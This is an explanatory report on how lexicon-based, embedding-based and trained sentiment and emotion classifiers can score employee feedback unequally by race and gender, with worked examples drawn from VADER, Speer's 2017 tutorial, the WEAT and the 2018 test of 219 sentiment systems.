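# Race and gender bias in sentiment and emotion analysis of employee feedback

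## How software scores employee text, and what counts as bias

Sentiment analysis uses software to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Emotion analysis names a feeling, such as anger or joy. Employers apply both to what staff write in surveys and chat, and to what managers and colleagues write about staff in reviews. Researchers have found that such software can treat people of different races or genders differently even when the feeling expressed or the work described is the same. Little of this evidence comes from employee feedback; most comes from tweets and sentences written to test the software. Several tests found less favourable scores for Black names and for African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Results for gender were mixed, with scores favouring women in some tests and men in others.

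Part of the software's early appeal was that it would be less biased than a human reader. SHRM, an American association for human-resources professionals, made that case in *Employee Sentiment Analysis Shows HR All the Feels* (2019). The head of personnel at one 200-employee company in the article had relied on "gut feeling" before the company bought a tool that tags comments as positive, negative or neutral. Whether such a tool is less biased depends on how it assigns those tags.

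### Three ways to score a comment

The simplest method counts words using a lexicon, a list in which every word already has a value. VADER, a program for scoring social media posts, has a widely used free lexicon. According to VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, ten people rated more than 9,000 candidate words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The makers kept the roughly 7,500 that had a non-zero average and on which the raters did not disagree too widely. "Great" has a value of 3.1 and "okay" 0.9. Kelber's teaching notebook, *Sentiment Analysis*, reproduces part of the list, in which "awful" and "abandoned" both have a value of −2.0.

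Take an invented survey comment: "My manager is great, but the new schedule is awful and I feel abandoned." Three of its words are in the lexicon, and the program gives the rest a value of zero. A plain sum comes to 3.1 − 2.0 − 2.0 = −0.9. VADER also applies some rules of grammar, which Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, set out line by line. A "not" just before a word multiplies the word's value by −0.74, and "very" pushes it 0.293 further from zero. Where a sentence contains "but", the program halves the values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5. So "great" shrinks to 1.55, each of the two complaints grows to −3.0, and the sum becomes −4.45. A last step squeezes the sum into a range from −1 to +1:

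score = sum / √(sum² + 15) = −4.45 / √(19.80 + 15) = −0.75

Without the rule for "but", the same comment would have scored −0.23.

Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn the number into a label, and the cut-offs in use differ by a factor of ten. VADER's *About the Scoring* gives +0.5 and −0.5 as typical values, while *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) uses +0.05 and −0.05. The invented comment is negative under both, but "The training was okay" scores 0.23, which is neutral under the first pair and positive under the second. A complaint that contains no listed word, such as "I have had four managers since March", scores exactly zero. One advantage of the method is that anyone can check the arithmetic.

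A trained classifier has no ready-made list of values. Its makers collect texts, ask people to label each one, and run a program that searches for the weights that best reproduce those labels. In the simplest case the result is a linear equation of the kind that Tay, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, use as their starting example (leaving out the error term):

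y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here y is the score, each x is a feature of the text, such as how often a word occurs, and each β is the weight of that feature. If the labellers marked most comments containing "ridiculous" as angry, the word gets a large weight for anger, which raises the anger score of any new comment that contains it. Larger classifiers replace the word counts with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear around it. They also replace the single equation with many layers of calculation, so that the surrounding words can change a word's effect. These classifiers are still trained to reproduce the human labels, which reflect whatever habits the labellers had.

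A user can give a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, an instruction instead of labelled examples. Smirnov and colleagues instructed nine such models to label a post "negative", "neutral" or "positive", and supplied the start of the answer so that the model only had to fill in the label. The instruction doesn't define "negative", so what counts as negative depends on the text the developers trained the model on and how they later adjusted it, and an employer can seldom inspect either.

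The methods differ a good deal in accuracy. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, a comparison written for social scientists, tested them on phrases from financial news, using a scale on which 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect separation of positive from negative. A lexicon made for finance scored 71.6, a trained classifier 99.9, and GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, above 99.99. These scores measure agreement with trained annotators about prose by professional writers. They don't show whether the software is as accurate on a warehouse worker's survey comment as on a press release, or equally accurate on comments from two different warehouse workers.

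### Text by an employee and text about one

For survey comments and chat messages, which employees write themselves, the main risk is bias by author, meaning that the score is wrong more often, or wrong in a certain direction, for text by people of a certain race or gender. The software usually has no field for the writer's race or gender, but people from different groups do not all write alike. For example, VADER's word list gives "ass" a value of −2.5. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) describes a construction in African American English (AAE) in which "his ass" acts as a pronoun and means little more than "him". Praise that uses this construction loses 2.5 points for a word that expresses no feeling.

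Peer reviews and performance reviews are written about an employee and include the employee's name and pronouns. The main risk in these reviews is bias by person mentioned, meaning that the score changes because the text names or describes someone of a certain race or gender. For example, "Ebony finished the audit early" and "Katie finished the audit early" should get the same score.

The division has exceptions. A survey comment may name a manager, and if the software misreads a reviewer's English, the colleague under review bears the consequences.

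Each risk needs its own kind of test. To test for bias by person mentioned, a researcher can write matched sentences, like the pair about the audit, that are identical except for a word that signals race or gender. Any difference in score then comes from that word. This method doesn't work for bias by author because two groups of people do not write the same sentences, so the researcher has to find out what the writers felt.

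### When a gap in scores is bias

Tay and colleagues take their definition of bias from psychological testing theory. A model has measurement bias when it gives different scores to two groups with the same true level of what it measures, or when it is less accurate for one of them. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to software that infers emotions. The definition does not require all groups to have equal average scores, since groups may really differ. For example, Tay and colleagues note that women report more extraversion and neuroticism than men on personality questionnaires.

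Two error rates describe the accuracy of software that marks a text as angry or not angry. The false positive rate is the share of texts without anger that the software marks as angry. The false negative rate is the share of angry texts that it marks as not angry. The invented figures below are for two groups of employees, with 1,000 comments from each group. Group B appears twice, under different assumptions.

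| | Group A | Group B, if equally angry | Group B, if angrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that are truly angry | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Angry and marked angry | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Not angry but marked angry | 80 | 220 | 60 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 27.5% | 10% |
| Share of all comments marked angry | 24% | 38% | 38% |

An employer who sees only the last row learns that the software scored 38% of group B's comments as angry, compared with 24% of group A's. If the two groups are equally angry, the whole gap is scoring error, and most of the group B comments scored as angry (220 out of 380) are not angry. If group B is angrier, perhaps because it has worse shifts or worse managers, the software makes errors at the same rate for both groups, and the employer should know about the gap. Adjusting the scores to remove it would hide a grievance. To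 tell these situations apart, the employer needs the first row, the share of comments that are actually angry, which the software's scores can't provide.

Some published fairness figures have this weakness. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* measures fairness by dividing the rate of positive predictions in one group by the rate in another, and treats a ratio of 1 as ideal. On a set of texts about healthcare, the ratio of the predicted anxiety rate among non-white authors to the rate among white authors was 0.85 for a lexicon-based method and 0.96 for GPT-4o. These ratios would show that GPT-4o is fairer if both groups were equally anxious. If they were not, an accurate method's ratio should differ from 1. In the table above, the ratio is 1.58 under both assumptions.

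Equal averages do not prove fairness either. Suppose true feeling runs from −1 to +1 and averages zero in both groups. The software reports it correctly for group A but halves every value for group B. Both average scores are zero, but an employee in group B whose true feeling is −0.8 gets a score of −0.4. If the cut-off for negative comments is −0.5, the software labels that employee's comment neutral. Tay and colleagues discuss this pattern, in which errors at the two ends of the scale cancel out.

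Missed feelings can create a false gap on their own, and Smirnov and colleagues work out how large it would be. Let the same fraction f of women and men express some feeling, and let the software miss it in a share e of the women's texts and a larger share, e + Δ, of the men's. It then detects f(1 − e) among the women and f(1 − e − Δ) among the men. The apparent excess among women is

k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

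and f has dropped out. With misses of 20% for women and 28% for men, k is 0.80 / 0.72 − 1, or about 11%. An all-female team would look 11% unhappier than an all-male team that felt exactly the same. Against a team that is half male, the false excess would be about 5%. The formula ignores false positives, which could widen the gap or narrow it. Even so, it is a useful check on any comparison between departments with different proportions of men and women.

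### Whose account of the feeling counts

All of this requires an independent record of what the writer felt. In most datasets, that record comes from annotators, who read each text and label the feeling in it. A smaller number use self-labels, which the writers give their own texts.

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then had six annotators and five language models label each post. Agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. One writer reported love, excitement and optimism in a post that introduced a pet dove in two short sentences, though the words express little of this. Annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race identified on average 39% of the emotions the writer had reported,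 compared with 35% for annotators who differed on at least two of those traits. The difference is small, and the sample could not show which trait was responsible. The language models did better than the human annotators on most emotions. More than half of the posts included pictures, which survey comments do not.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) collected emotion labels for customer-service messages from both the writers and outside readers. The outside readers labeled some messages neutral when the writers had reported annoyance. Polite irritation is probably common in employee surveys too.

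This kind of disagreement adds noise. It becomes bias when annotators misread one group more than another, because a classifier trained on their labels repeats the misreading, and a test against the same kind of labels counts it as correct. There is some evidence of unequal misreading in a dataset that Smirnov and colleagues re-examined. Annotators guessed the emotion behind short written accounts, and 27.8% of their labels were wrong for men's texts, compared with 23.6% for women's.

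One remedy is to choose annotators carefully. When Dorn and colleagues compared false positive rates between AAE and General American English, they had only three Black annotators, all fluent in AAE, set the standard for tweets with many features of the dialect. They call these labels "silver" rather than "gold" because so small a group cannot represent a whole community.

Self-labels don't rely on an outside reader, so they are the better standard for how employees feel, but they have problems too. Li and colleagues found self-labels that looked careless and had no way to check them. Two groups might also use the same label differently, which would be measurement bias in the standard. The posts that Smirnov and colleagues studied come from TalkLife, a platform people join to share their feelings, but an employee who has to pick a mood on a form the employer will read has reasons to pick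 a milder one.

Dorn and colleagues' test of dialect relies on annotators' labels, while Smirnov and colleagues' main test of gender relies on self-labels, so their error rates are not directly comparable.

Neither standard is enough for text about an employee. A manager may sincerely write a harsh review, and the software may correctly score it as harsh, but the employee may still not deserve it. Checking whether the review is deserved requires measuring the employee's work.

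### Where bias can enter

Errors can pass from one stage of scoring to the next. In an example from Tay and colleagues, software transcribes recorded speech less accurately when the speaker uses a dialect, so the sentiment program scores a faulty transcript. For written comments, errors can enter at five main points.

A lexicon's scores depend on who rated its words. Mohammad (2018) found that such ratings differ with the rater's age, gender and personality, which is relevant even to large lexicons such as *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (2025), with human ratings for more than 55,000 English words and phrases. Word embeddings are computed from the words that appear near each other, so a name that often appears near unpleasant words can lower a score. If labelled training data includes few texts by one group, or mostly angry ones, the classifier can treat signs of the group as signs of anger. Annotators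 may also read hostility into a phrase that is friendly among the people who use it. The feedback itself may treat people unequally before any software scores it. VADER gives "ambitious" +2.1 and "aggressive" −0.6, so if a manager uses the first word for a man and the second for a woman who behaves the same way, their scores will differ even if the software makes no errors.

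## Names scored by a classifier built from word embeddings and a word list

VADER's word list has no entry for "Ebony" or "Katie", so swapping one name for the other leaves a comment's score unchanged. A classifier built on word embeddings can score both names, even though nobody has labelled either as good or bad. Robyn Speer, a developer of the language database ConceptNet, showed how this happens in a July 2017 tutorial, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. At each step Speer made the most ordinary choice, using free materials that were popular at the time.

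### How a name gets a score

Speer started with GloVe, a set of word embeddings computed from a large crawl of the web. The version in the tutorial has a vector of 300 numbers for each of about 1.9 million words, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Speer also used a lexicon that Hu and Liu had published in 2004, which sorts words into positive and negative without rating how positive or negative they are.

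Speer looked up the vector of every word in the lexicon, set aside a tenth of the words for testing, and trained a logistic classifier on the rest. This is a linear equation whose features are the 300 numbers:

score = b + θ₁v₁ + θ₂v₂ + … + θ₃₀₀v₃₀₀ = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here v₁ to v₃₀₀ are the numbers in the word's vector, each θ is a weight found in training, b is a constant, and p is the probability that the word is positive. The score is in log-odds, so 0 means even odds and 2.2 means odds of about nine to one that the word is positive.

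The classifier labeled about 95% of the test words correctly. It scored "world-famous" at 6.9 and "totalitarian" at −10.9. It also correctly scored the misspelling "disapointment" as negative (−8.7), but it scored "taxing" as slightly positive.

The weights belong to positions in the vector, so the equation gives a score to any word that has a vector, even if the word is not in the lexicon. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the weights were 6 and −1, and b was zero. A name with the vector (0.4, 0.2) would score 2.2, and a name with the vector (−0.3, 0.2) would score −2.0. The scores would differ only because the two names tend to appear in different kinds of text. The classifier scores names the same way it scores other unlisted words, which developers want it to handle because people make spelling mistakes and no lexicon is complete.

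Speer scored each sentence by averaging the scores of its words. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, while the same sentence scored 1.41 with "Chinese" and 0.39 with "Mexican." Speer had earlier seen Mexican restaurants come out lower for no good reason in an analysis of restaurant reviews. Scores also varied with the name in a sentence: "My name is Emily" scored 2.23, compared with 1.40 for Heather, 0.98 for Yvette and −0.47 for Shaniqua.

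### How far one name moves a comment

The scores of the Emily and Shaniqua sentences differ by 2.70. Each score is an average over four words, and only the name changes, so the names differ by 4 × 2.70 = 10.8 log-odds. Changing "world-famous" to "fragile" (−4.0) would lower a sentence's score by about as much as changing Emily to Shaniqua.

Swapping the names has a smaller effect in a longer text with the same number of mentions. If a text of n words contains the name k times, the swap moves its score by 10.8 × k / n. That is 0.54 for a 20-word comment with one mention, and also for a 200-word performance review with ten. If the employer counts any score below zero as negative, every 20-word comment that mentions "Emily" once and scores between 0 and 0.54 would become negative with "Shaniqua" in her place.

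Averaging many comments about one person tends to cancel random errors, but the person's name is the same in all of them, so collecting more comments would not remove its effect.

### The test over 153 names

Two names are weak evidence, and this pair is an extreme one, so Speer scored 153 names from four lists. The lists contain names typical of white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim people, mostly from a United States perspective. Speer summarized the differences with the F-statistic, which divides the variation between the groups by the variation within them and would be close to 1 if the groups did not differ. For GloVe it was 13.0, and a value that high would occur by chance about once in eight million tries.

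Group membership accounted for 21% of the variation in scores, so most of the variation was between names on the same list. "Hank" scored 0.39 and "Megan" 2.16, both from the white list, while "Alya", from the Arab and Muslim list, scored 3.92. Knowing an employee's race would not have been enough to predict their name's score. The F-statistic covers all four lists at once, so it does not isolate the gap between Black and white names.

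Speer then tried to fix the problem by teaching the classifier that some words are neutral, but adding 800 neutral words, with a strong weight on predicting neutrality, changed little. Speer also replaced GloVe with word2vec, whose vectors come from Google News, on the theory that journalism would be a cleaner source than the open web. With word2vec, accuracy was 94.3% and F rose to 15.6.

The third attempt used ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of word vectors adjusted to weaken ethnic and gender associations, though such methods have critics. F fell to 3.8, and accuracy rose to 97.5%. Speer concluded that there was no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The experiment gives some support to that conclusion, but Numberbatch, unlike GloVe, also draws on ConceptNet's database of general knowledge, which could explain the gain in accuracy. The remaining difference between groups was larger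 than chance would usually produce (p = 0.012), and Speer did not consider the problem solved.

### Where the associations come from

The lists of white and Black names came from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), published in *Science* three months earlier. The paper adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test, for word embeddings. In the original test, people sort words as fast as they can, and psychologists compare how quickly they pair, for example, white and Black names with pleasant words. The adapted version, the Word Embedding Association Test, replaces reaction time with the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

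For a single word w, a set of pleasant words A and a set of unpleasant words B, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive value means that w is closer to the pleasant words. To compare two sets of names, X and Y, the test uses an effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the names)

Caliskan and colleagues used 32 European American names, 32 African American names, 25 pleasant words such as "love" and "honest", and 25 unpleasant ones such as "poison" and "jail". For GloVe vectors, the effect size d was 1.41 out of a maximum of 2, with the European American names closer to the pleasant words. Randomly shuffling the names between the two sets would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred million shuffles.

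They repeated the test with names from a hiring experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name. Applicants with white names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. The repeated test had an effect size of 1.50 with the original pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 with a shorter list.

GloVe derives these associations from text. It counts which words occur within ten words of each other, in this case across a crawl of 840 billion words, and compresses the counts into vectors. A name ends up near the unpleasant words because people have used it in similar contexts. Some of that text is hostile, but sympathetic reporting on poor neighbourhoods or prisons could have the same effect, because the unpleasant list includes "poverty" and "jail". A reader commenting on Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human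 biases*, Narayanan's account of the research, noted that even a rant against a stereotype would probably strengthen it in the vectors, because the rant puts the same words together. A low score for a name is therefore weak evidence about what any writer thinks of people with that name.

In the *Science* paper, male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (d = 1.81). These gender results do not suggest lower sentiment scores for women, because neither list measures pleasantness. "Family" is one of the 25 pleasant words, so the association could just as well raise a woman's score.

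Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) had predicted Speer's result in an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They described a simple program that scores each word by its closeness to positive and negative words and then adds up the scores. They argued that it would rate a sentence lower if an African American name replaced a European American one. They also warned that deleting names would not solve the problem, since other words can stand in for race. An employer who removes every name from a set of comments still leaves in words like "Mexican", as in the restaurant sentences.

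Later work found weaknesses in the association test. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that when each set contains a single name, the effect size is always at its maximum, however small the difference between the two names' scores. This is because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so dividing the distance by it always gives 2. The choice of pleasant and unpleasant words can also determine whether a result is significant. According to *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024), the test can confirm a stereotype, but a null result does not prove that there is none.

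The finding on race doesn't depend on one pair of names, since each set had 32 names and a second set of names gave a similar result. But the effect size, d, measures the gap between two sets relative to their spread, not the absolute gap. The similar effect sizes for flowers and insects (1.50) and for names (1.41) therefore don't mean that the program would score the names almost as differently as "rose" and "cockroach".

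### A measure based on predicted negativity

Because an effect size in cosines is hard to translate into scores, Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, proposed measuring the output of a classifier instead. They trained a logistic classifier on the Hu and Liu lexicon, much as Speer had, and had it predict the probability that each of t words for a group of people, such as nationalities, is negative. They then divided each probability by the total, so that the resulting shares P₁ to Pₜ add up to 1, and calculated how far the shares are from equal:

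relative negative sentiment bias = Σ Pᵢ ln(t × Pᵢ)

The result is zero if every group has the same share. Suppose the classifier gives one of two nationalities a 60% probability of being negative and the other 20%. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the measure is 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 = 0.13. Probabilities of 6% and 2% would also give 0.13, although the classifier would then be nearly certain that both words are positive. The measure shows relative inequality, so a user has to check the probabilities to see which group is worse off and whether any label would change.

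Sweeney and Najafian applied it to words for national origin and religion, not to names or gender. For religion, the values were 0.37 for GloVe, 0.10 for word2vec and 0.03 for ConceptNet. The table shows their results for national origin beside those of the other two experiments. The units differ, so only the order within each column can be compared across experiments.

| Word embeddings | Speer: F over 153 names | Caliskan and colleagues: d for white and Black names | Sweeney and Najafian: national origin |
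|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 13.0 | 1.41 | 0.62 |
| word2vec | 15.6 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| ConceptNet | 3.8 | not tested | 0.01 |

ConceptNet shows the least bias in every test that includes it. Word2vec is more biased than GloVe in Speer's test but clearly less biased in the other two. The tests used different words, and Speer's GloVe vectors were trained on a smaller crawl than those of Caliskan and colleagues. A developer choosing between word2vec and GloVe to reduce bias could therefore have picked either one, depending on the test used.

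### Word lists on their own

Speer mentions an alternative, which is to count only words that appear in the lexicon instead of inferring scores for other words. Names then have no effect, unless they are also ordinary words, like Joy. The program misses more of the feeling in a text, and its results are "no more biased than whoever made the list".

Compiling a word list requires some arbitrary choices. Hu and Liu's lexicon lists "ambitious" and "humorous" as positive but "audacious" and "comical" as negative. Sweeney and Najafian assumed that this lexicon was unbiased so that they could attribute any gap to the embeddings. Words for groups of people are a more direct problem. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) reports that TextBlob, a free lexicon-based scoring program, gives "You're white" a score of 0 and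 "You're black" a score of −0.17. VADER scores neither sentence as negative.

Emotion lexicons have similar entries. In *Hell Hath No Fury?*, Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021) examined the NRC emotion lexicon, which links 14,182 words to eight emotions or to none. They found "blackness" marked for fear and sadness, "lesbian" for disgust and sadness, and "mosque" for anger. A tool that uses this lexicon would therefore count one anger word in an invented survey comment such as "Could the Friday shift end earlier so that I can get to the mosque?"

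The way the lexicon's makers collected its labels helps to explain this. About 2,000 online workers saw each word without a sentence around it and rated how much it was associated with anger, fear and so on. Zad and colleagues argue that this wording prompts people to search for a connection, and that also asking how much a word is *not* associated with anger would have balanced it. They estimate that a few hundred or more entries are plainly wrong or biased, including harmless oddities such as "architecture" for trust. After they corrected the list by hand, a program that used it detected emotions in fairy tales somewhat better.

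Makers of such lexicons know about the problem. *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment* (2020) acknowledges that some lexicons give low values to certain demographic groups, and that the emotions a word evokes differ between cultures. Because a lexicon has only one value per word, that value can reflect only one community's usage, as with "ass" in VADER.

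Lexicons may still do less damage here than trained classifiers. Resende and colleagues compared scores for "All my friends on the porch and never in the house" with scores for an AAE version that has dialect spellings and a reclaimed slur in place of "friends". Flair, a trained sentiment classifier, dropped from 0.98 to −0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1. TextBlob and VADER, which use lexicons, gave both versions 0. For VADER, however, the study recorded only the negative part of the score, which is 0 when the program finds no negative words. VADER's overall scores could still differ, for example if it counted "friends" as positive.

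Across four collections of tweets, video captions and interviews, Resende and colleagues concluded that lexicon-based tools were less biased against AAE expressions than trained ones. Much of that difference comes from classifiers that score toxicity, and the results for the three sentiment tools are less clear. After controls for swearing, grammar and other features, VADER gave more negative scores to tweets with more AAE expressions, while the link was not significant for Flair. In the interviews, the link was significant for Flair but not for VADER. *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020) gives the lexicons a clearer advantage. It compared texts in AAE and standard English with the same intent. DistilBERT, a trained classifier, produced a 7.7% excess of negative labels on the AAE texts. The average of VADER and TextBlob produced a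 1.8% excess of negative and neutral labels combined.

### What newer systems inherit

Averaging fixed word vectors was standard in the mid-2010s but is now outdated. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and its successors compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, using the sentence around it. The effect of a name then depends on the sentence, so the figure of 10.8 log-odds can't be applied to a current product. Developers also usually train on labelled sentences instead of labelled words. A classifier trained on sentences can learn that a name carries no feeling if the training data has enough names of every kind in both happy and unhappy contexts.

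Newer systems share the source of the problem because they also learn from very large amounts of human-written text. Researchers have also applied the association test to these systems. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) took word vectors from each of BERT's internal layers, ran the test on every layer and averaged the effect sizes. It fed in each word by itself, so the results describe the associations of isolated words and cannot show how a classifier built on BERT would score a full comment.

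Researchers still use lexicons with little change. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) used VADER to compare African American English (AAE) written by people with imitations by three language models. The average sentiment score was 0.135 for the human sentences and 0.260 for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o may well write more cheerfully than people do, but if VADER misreads real AAE more often than imitations, part of that gap comes from its word list.

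These tests on isolated words cannot show how a finished system will score a sentence that contains a name. That requires running sentences through the system itself, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) did with 219 systems in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*.

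## The 2018 test of 219 sentiment systems with matched sentences

Kiritchenko and Mohammad, of the National Research Council Canada, tested programs that 50 teams had built to win a competition, SemEval-2018 Task 1: Affect in Tweets. Speer had examined one simple classifier built as a demonstration.

The competition had five tasks, each requiring scores from 0 to 1. Four were for the intensity of a tweeter's anger, fear, joy or sadness, and the fifth was for valence, where 1 is the most positive. Teams entered one or more tasks, and the 219 "systems" are the resulting sets of scores: 46 each for anger, fear and sadness, 45 for joy and 36 for valence. A team that entered all five tasks counts at least five times, so the 219 results are not independent.

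Each team trained its program on labelled tweets and ran it on two files. The organisers ranked the teams by their results on the first, which contained further tweets. They described the second only as a test set of unknown origin and revealed after the competition that it was a test for bias, so no team could have adjusted its program to pass.

### How the test worked

The second file was the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which contains 8,640 matched sentences made from 11 templates. Seven templates have a slot for a person and a slot for an emotion word, as in "Latoya feels angry" or "The conversation with my dad was heartbreaking". The other four express no emotion, as in "I saw Josh in the market".

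Sixty words or phrases can fill the person slot. Forty are first names from the lists that Caliskan and colleagues used, ten each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The other twenty form ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "my sister" and "my brother". Seven templates also take one of 20 emotion words and four do not, so the total is 7 × 20 × 60 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences.

For race, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the average score for the 20 Black names with the average for the 20 white names in each combination of template and emotion word. That gave 144 comparisons per submission. For gender, they compared the scores of the two sentences in each of the ten pairs, and also compared the average for female names with the average for male names. That gave 11 comparisons for each of the 144 combinations, or 1,584 per submission.

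A paired t-test then checked whether the gaps leaned consistently one way:

t = mean gap / (standard deviation of the gaps / √n)

where n is the number of comparisons. Testing 219 submissions for both race and gender takes 438 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 22 of them would come out significant by chance even if no program had any bias. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore divided the threshold by 438, which lowered it to about 0.0001.

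Small gaps can still pass this stricter test if they are consistent. With 1,584 comparisons, the mean gap only has to reach about a tenth of the standard deviation, and with 144 about a third. A "significant" result in this study means that a program reliably scored one group's sentences higher on average, possibly by very little.

### Results for race and gender

The table shows how many submissions leaned each way.

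| Score | Black names higher | Black names lower | No significant race gap | Female higher | Female lower | No significant gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Valence | 4 | 29 | 3 | 22 | 9 | 5 |

Most submissions gave sentences with Black names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and lower scores for joy and valence. The gender results were mixed. On valence, 22 of 36 submissions scored the female sentences as more positive and 9 scored them as less positive. Submissions more often gave the female sentences higher scores for both anger and joy, but most gave the male sentences higher scores for fear.

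Race gaps were more common than gender gaps but smaller. Among the 29 submissions that gave Black names lower valence, the gap averaged 0.011 in comparisons where Black names scored lower and 0.003 where they scored higher. Among the 22 submissions that gave women higher valence, the gap averaged 0.023 in comparisons where women scored higher and 0.013 where they scored lower. The race gaps were smaller partly because those comparisons averaged over 20 names, which smooths out the effect of any one name, while most gender comparisons used just two sentences.

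In the submissions with a significant lean, average gaps stayed below 0.03, or 3% of the scale. The largest single gap was 0.34, for a gender pair, evidently excluding one very inaccurate program whose gaps covered the whole range from −1 to 1. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that longer texts may contain several gendered words, whose effects could add up, and that the practical effect of a small consistent gap depends on how people use the scores.

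A submission without a significant gap could still score individual sentences differently when the gender changed. On anger, the scores of the 12 submissions in that group shifted by about 0.04, sometimes up and sometimes down. Scores shifted by less than 0.02 in the submissions that consistently rated sentences about women higher. The first group's shifts largely cancel out on average, but they distort individual scores more.

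Accuracy was not a reliable guide to bias either. Most of the submissions without a significant gap did poorly on the ordinary tweets. The five most accurate submissions for each task all had a significant race gap, except for one on anger and one on fear. On the valence task, though, changing the name affected the scores of the most accurate submissions less than those of moderately accurate ones.

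The four templates without emotion words are the closest to the factual statements in a performance review. On these templates, 5 of the 36 valence submissions scored female sentences significantly higher and none scored them lower. Significance was harder to reach with only 44 comparisons, but the average gaps were slightly larger than on the full set. When a sentence contains no emotion word, the word for the person may influence the score more.

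### A clue about the source

Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not determine the cause because they did not have enough information about the materials each team had used. Many teams combined neural networks trained on other text with sentiment lexicons. The organisers' baseline program learned a weight for each word from only the labelled tweets, without a neural network or a lexicon.

On race, the baseline's bias was the reverse of most submissions' on every score except joy. It gave white names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and Black names higher scores for valence. If the labelled tweets had produced the pattern seen in most submissions, the baseline should have shown it too, which suggests that the pattern came from what the teams added, such as word embeddings, lexicons or extra tweets. Embeddings are the likelier source because most hand-made lexicons don't include names, and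 embeddings had already had this effect in Speer's classifier.

The evidence for that inference is thin. The baseline's race gaps all lay within a range of 0.002, so saying it had no race pattern would be almost as accurate. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also caution that a learning method can strengthen, reverse or hide a bias in the training data.

Embeddings can evidently introduce a race gap, but they don't always do so. Câmara, Taneja and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Multilingual Margins*, later trained a program on the competition's emotion data using averaged word embeddings, much as Speer had averaged word scores. They found no significant difference between Black and white names on any of the four emotions.

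The labelled tweets are a more plausible source of the gender bias than of the race bias. The baseline's gender gaps were far larger than its race gaps, with ranges of 0.09 to 0.2, and it agreed with the majority on valence and fear. Words such as "mom" and "girlfriend" probably appear often enough in tweets for a program to learn a weight for them, but "Lakisha" probably does not.

### Do the results depend on the wording?

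The test sentences are short and artificial, and most of them name the feeling outright, which employees often don't do. The systems were also trained to score the feelings of the person writing, but "Alonzo feels angry" describes someone else's. The name still shouldn't affect the score, but the gap between matched sentences may be a different size in ordinary text.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, checked how much the templates' exact wording matters. They wrote 40 variants of the seven emotional templates with nearly the same meaning, changing "The situation makes her feel angry", for example, to "She is feeling angry due to the situation". They then trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on the competition's valence data and tested each template separately for a gender gap.

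The result changed for 13 of the 40 variants. In nine cases a significant gap in favour of men disappeared, in three a gap in favour of men appeared, and in one the gap switched to favour women. A test with a single template could therefore easily give a misleading result. But the direction of the gap was more stable, with 28 of the 40 variants favouring men and only one favouring women.

Results on six of the seven original templates also favoured men, whereas most of the 2018 valence submissions had favoured women. The training data and test sentences were largely the same, so the gender result seems to depend heavily on the program. Seshadri and colleagues did not test race.

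Other template tests have the same weakness. In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025), one kind of template showed gender associations in BERT and another showed none.

### What a name signals besides race

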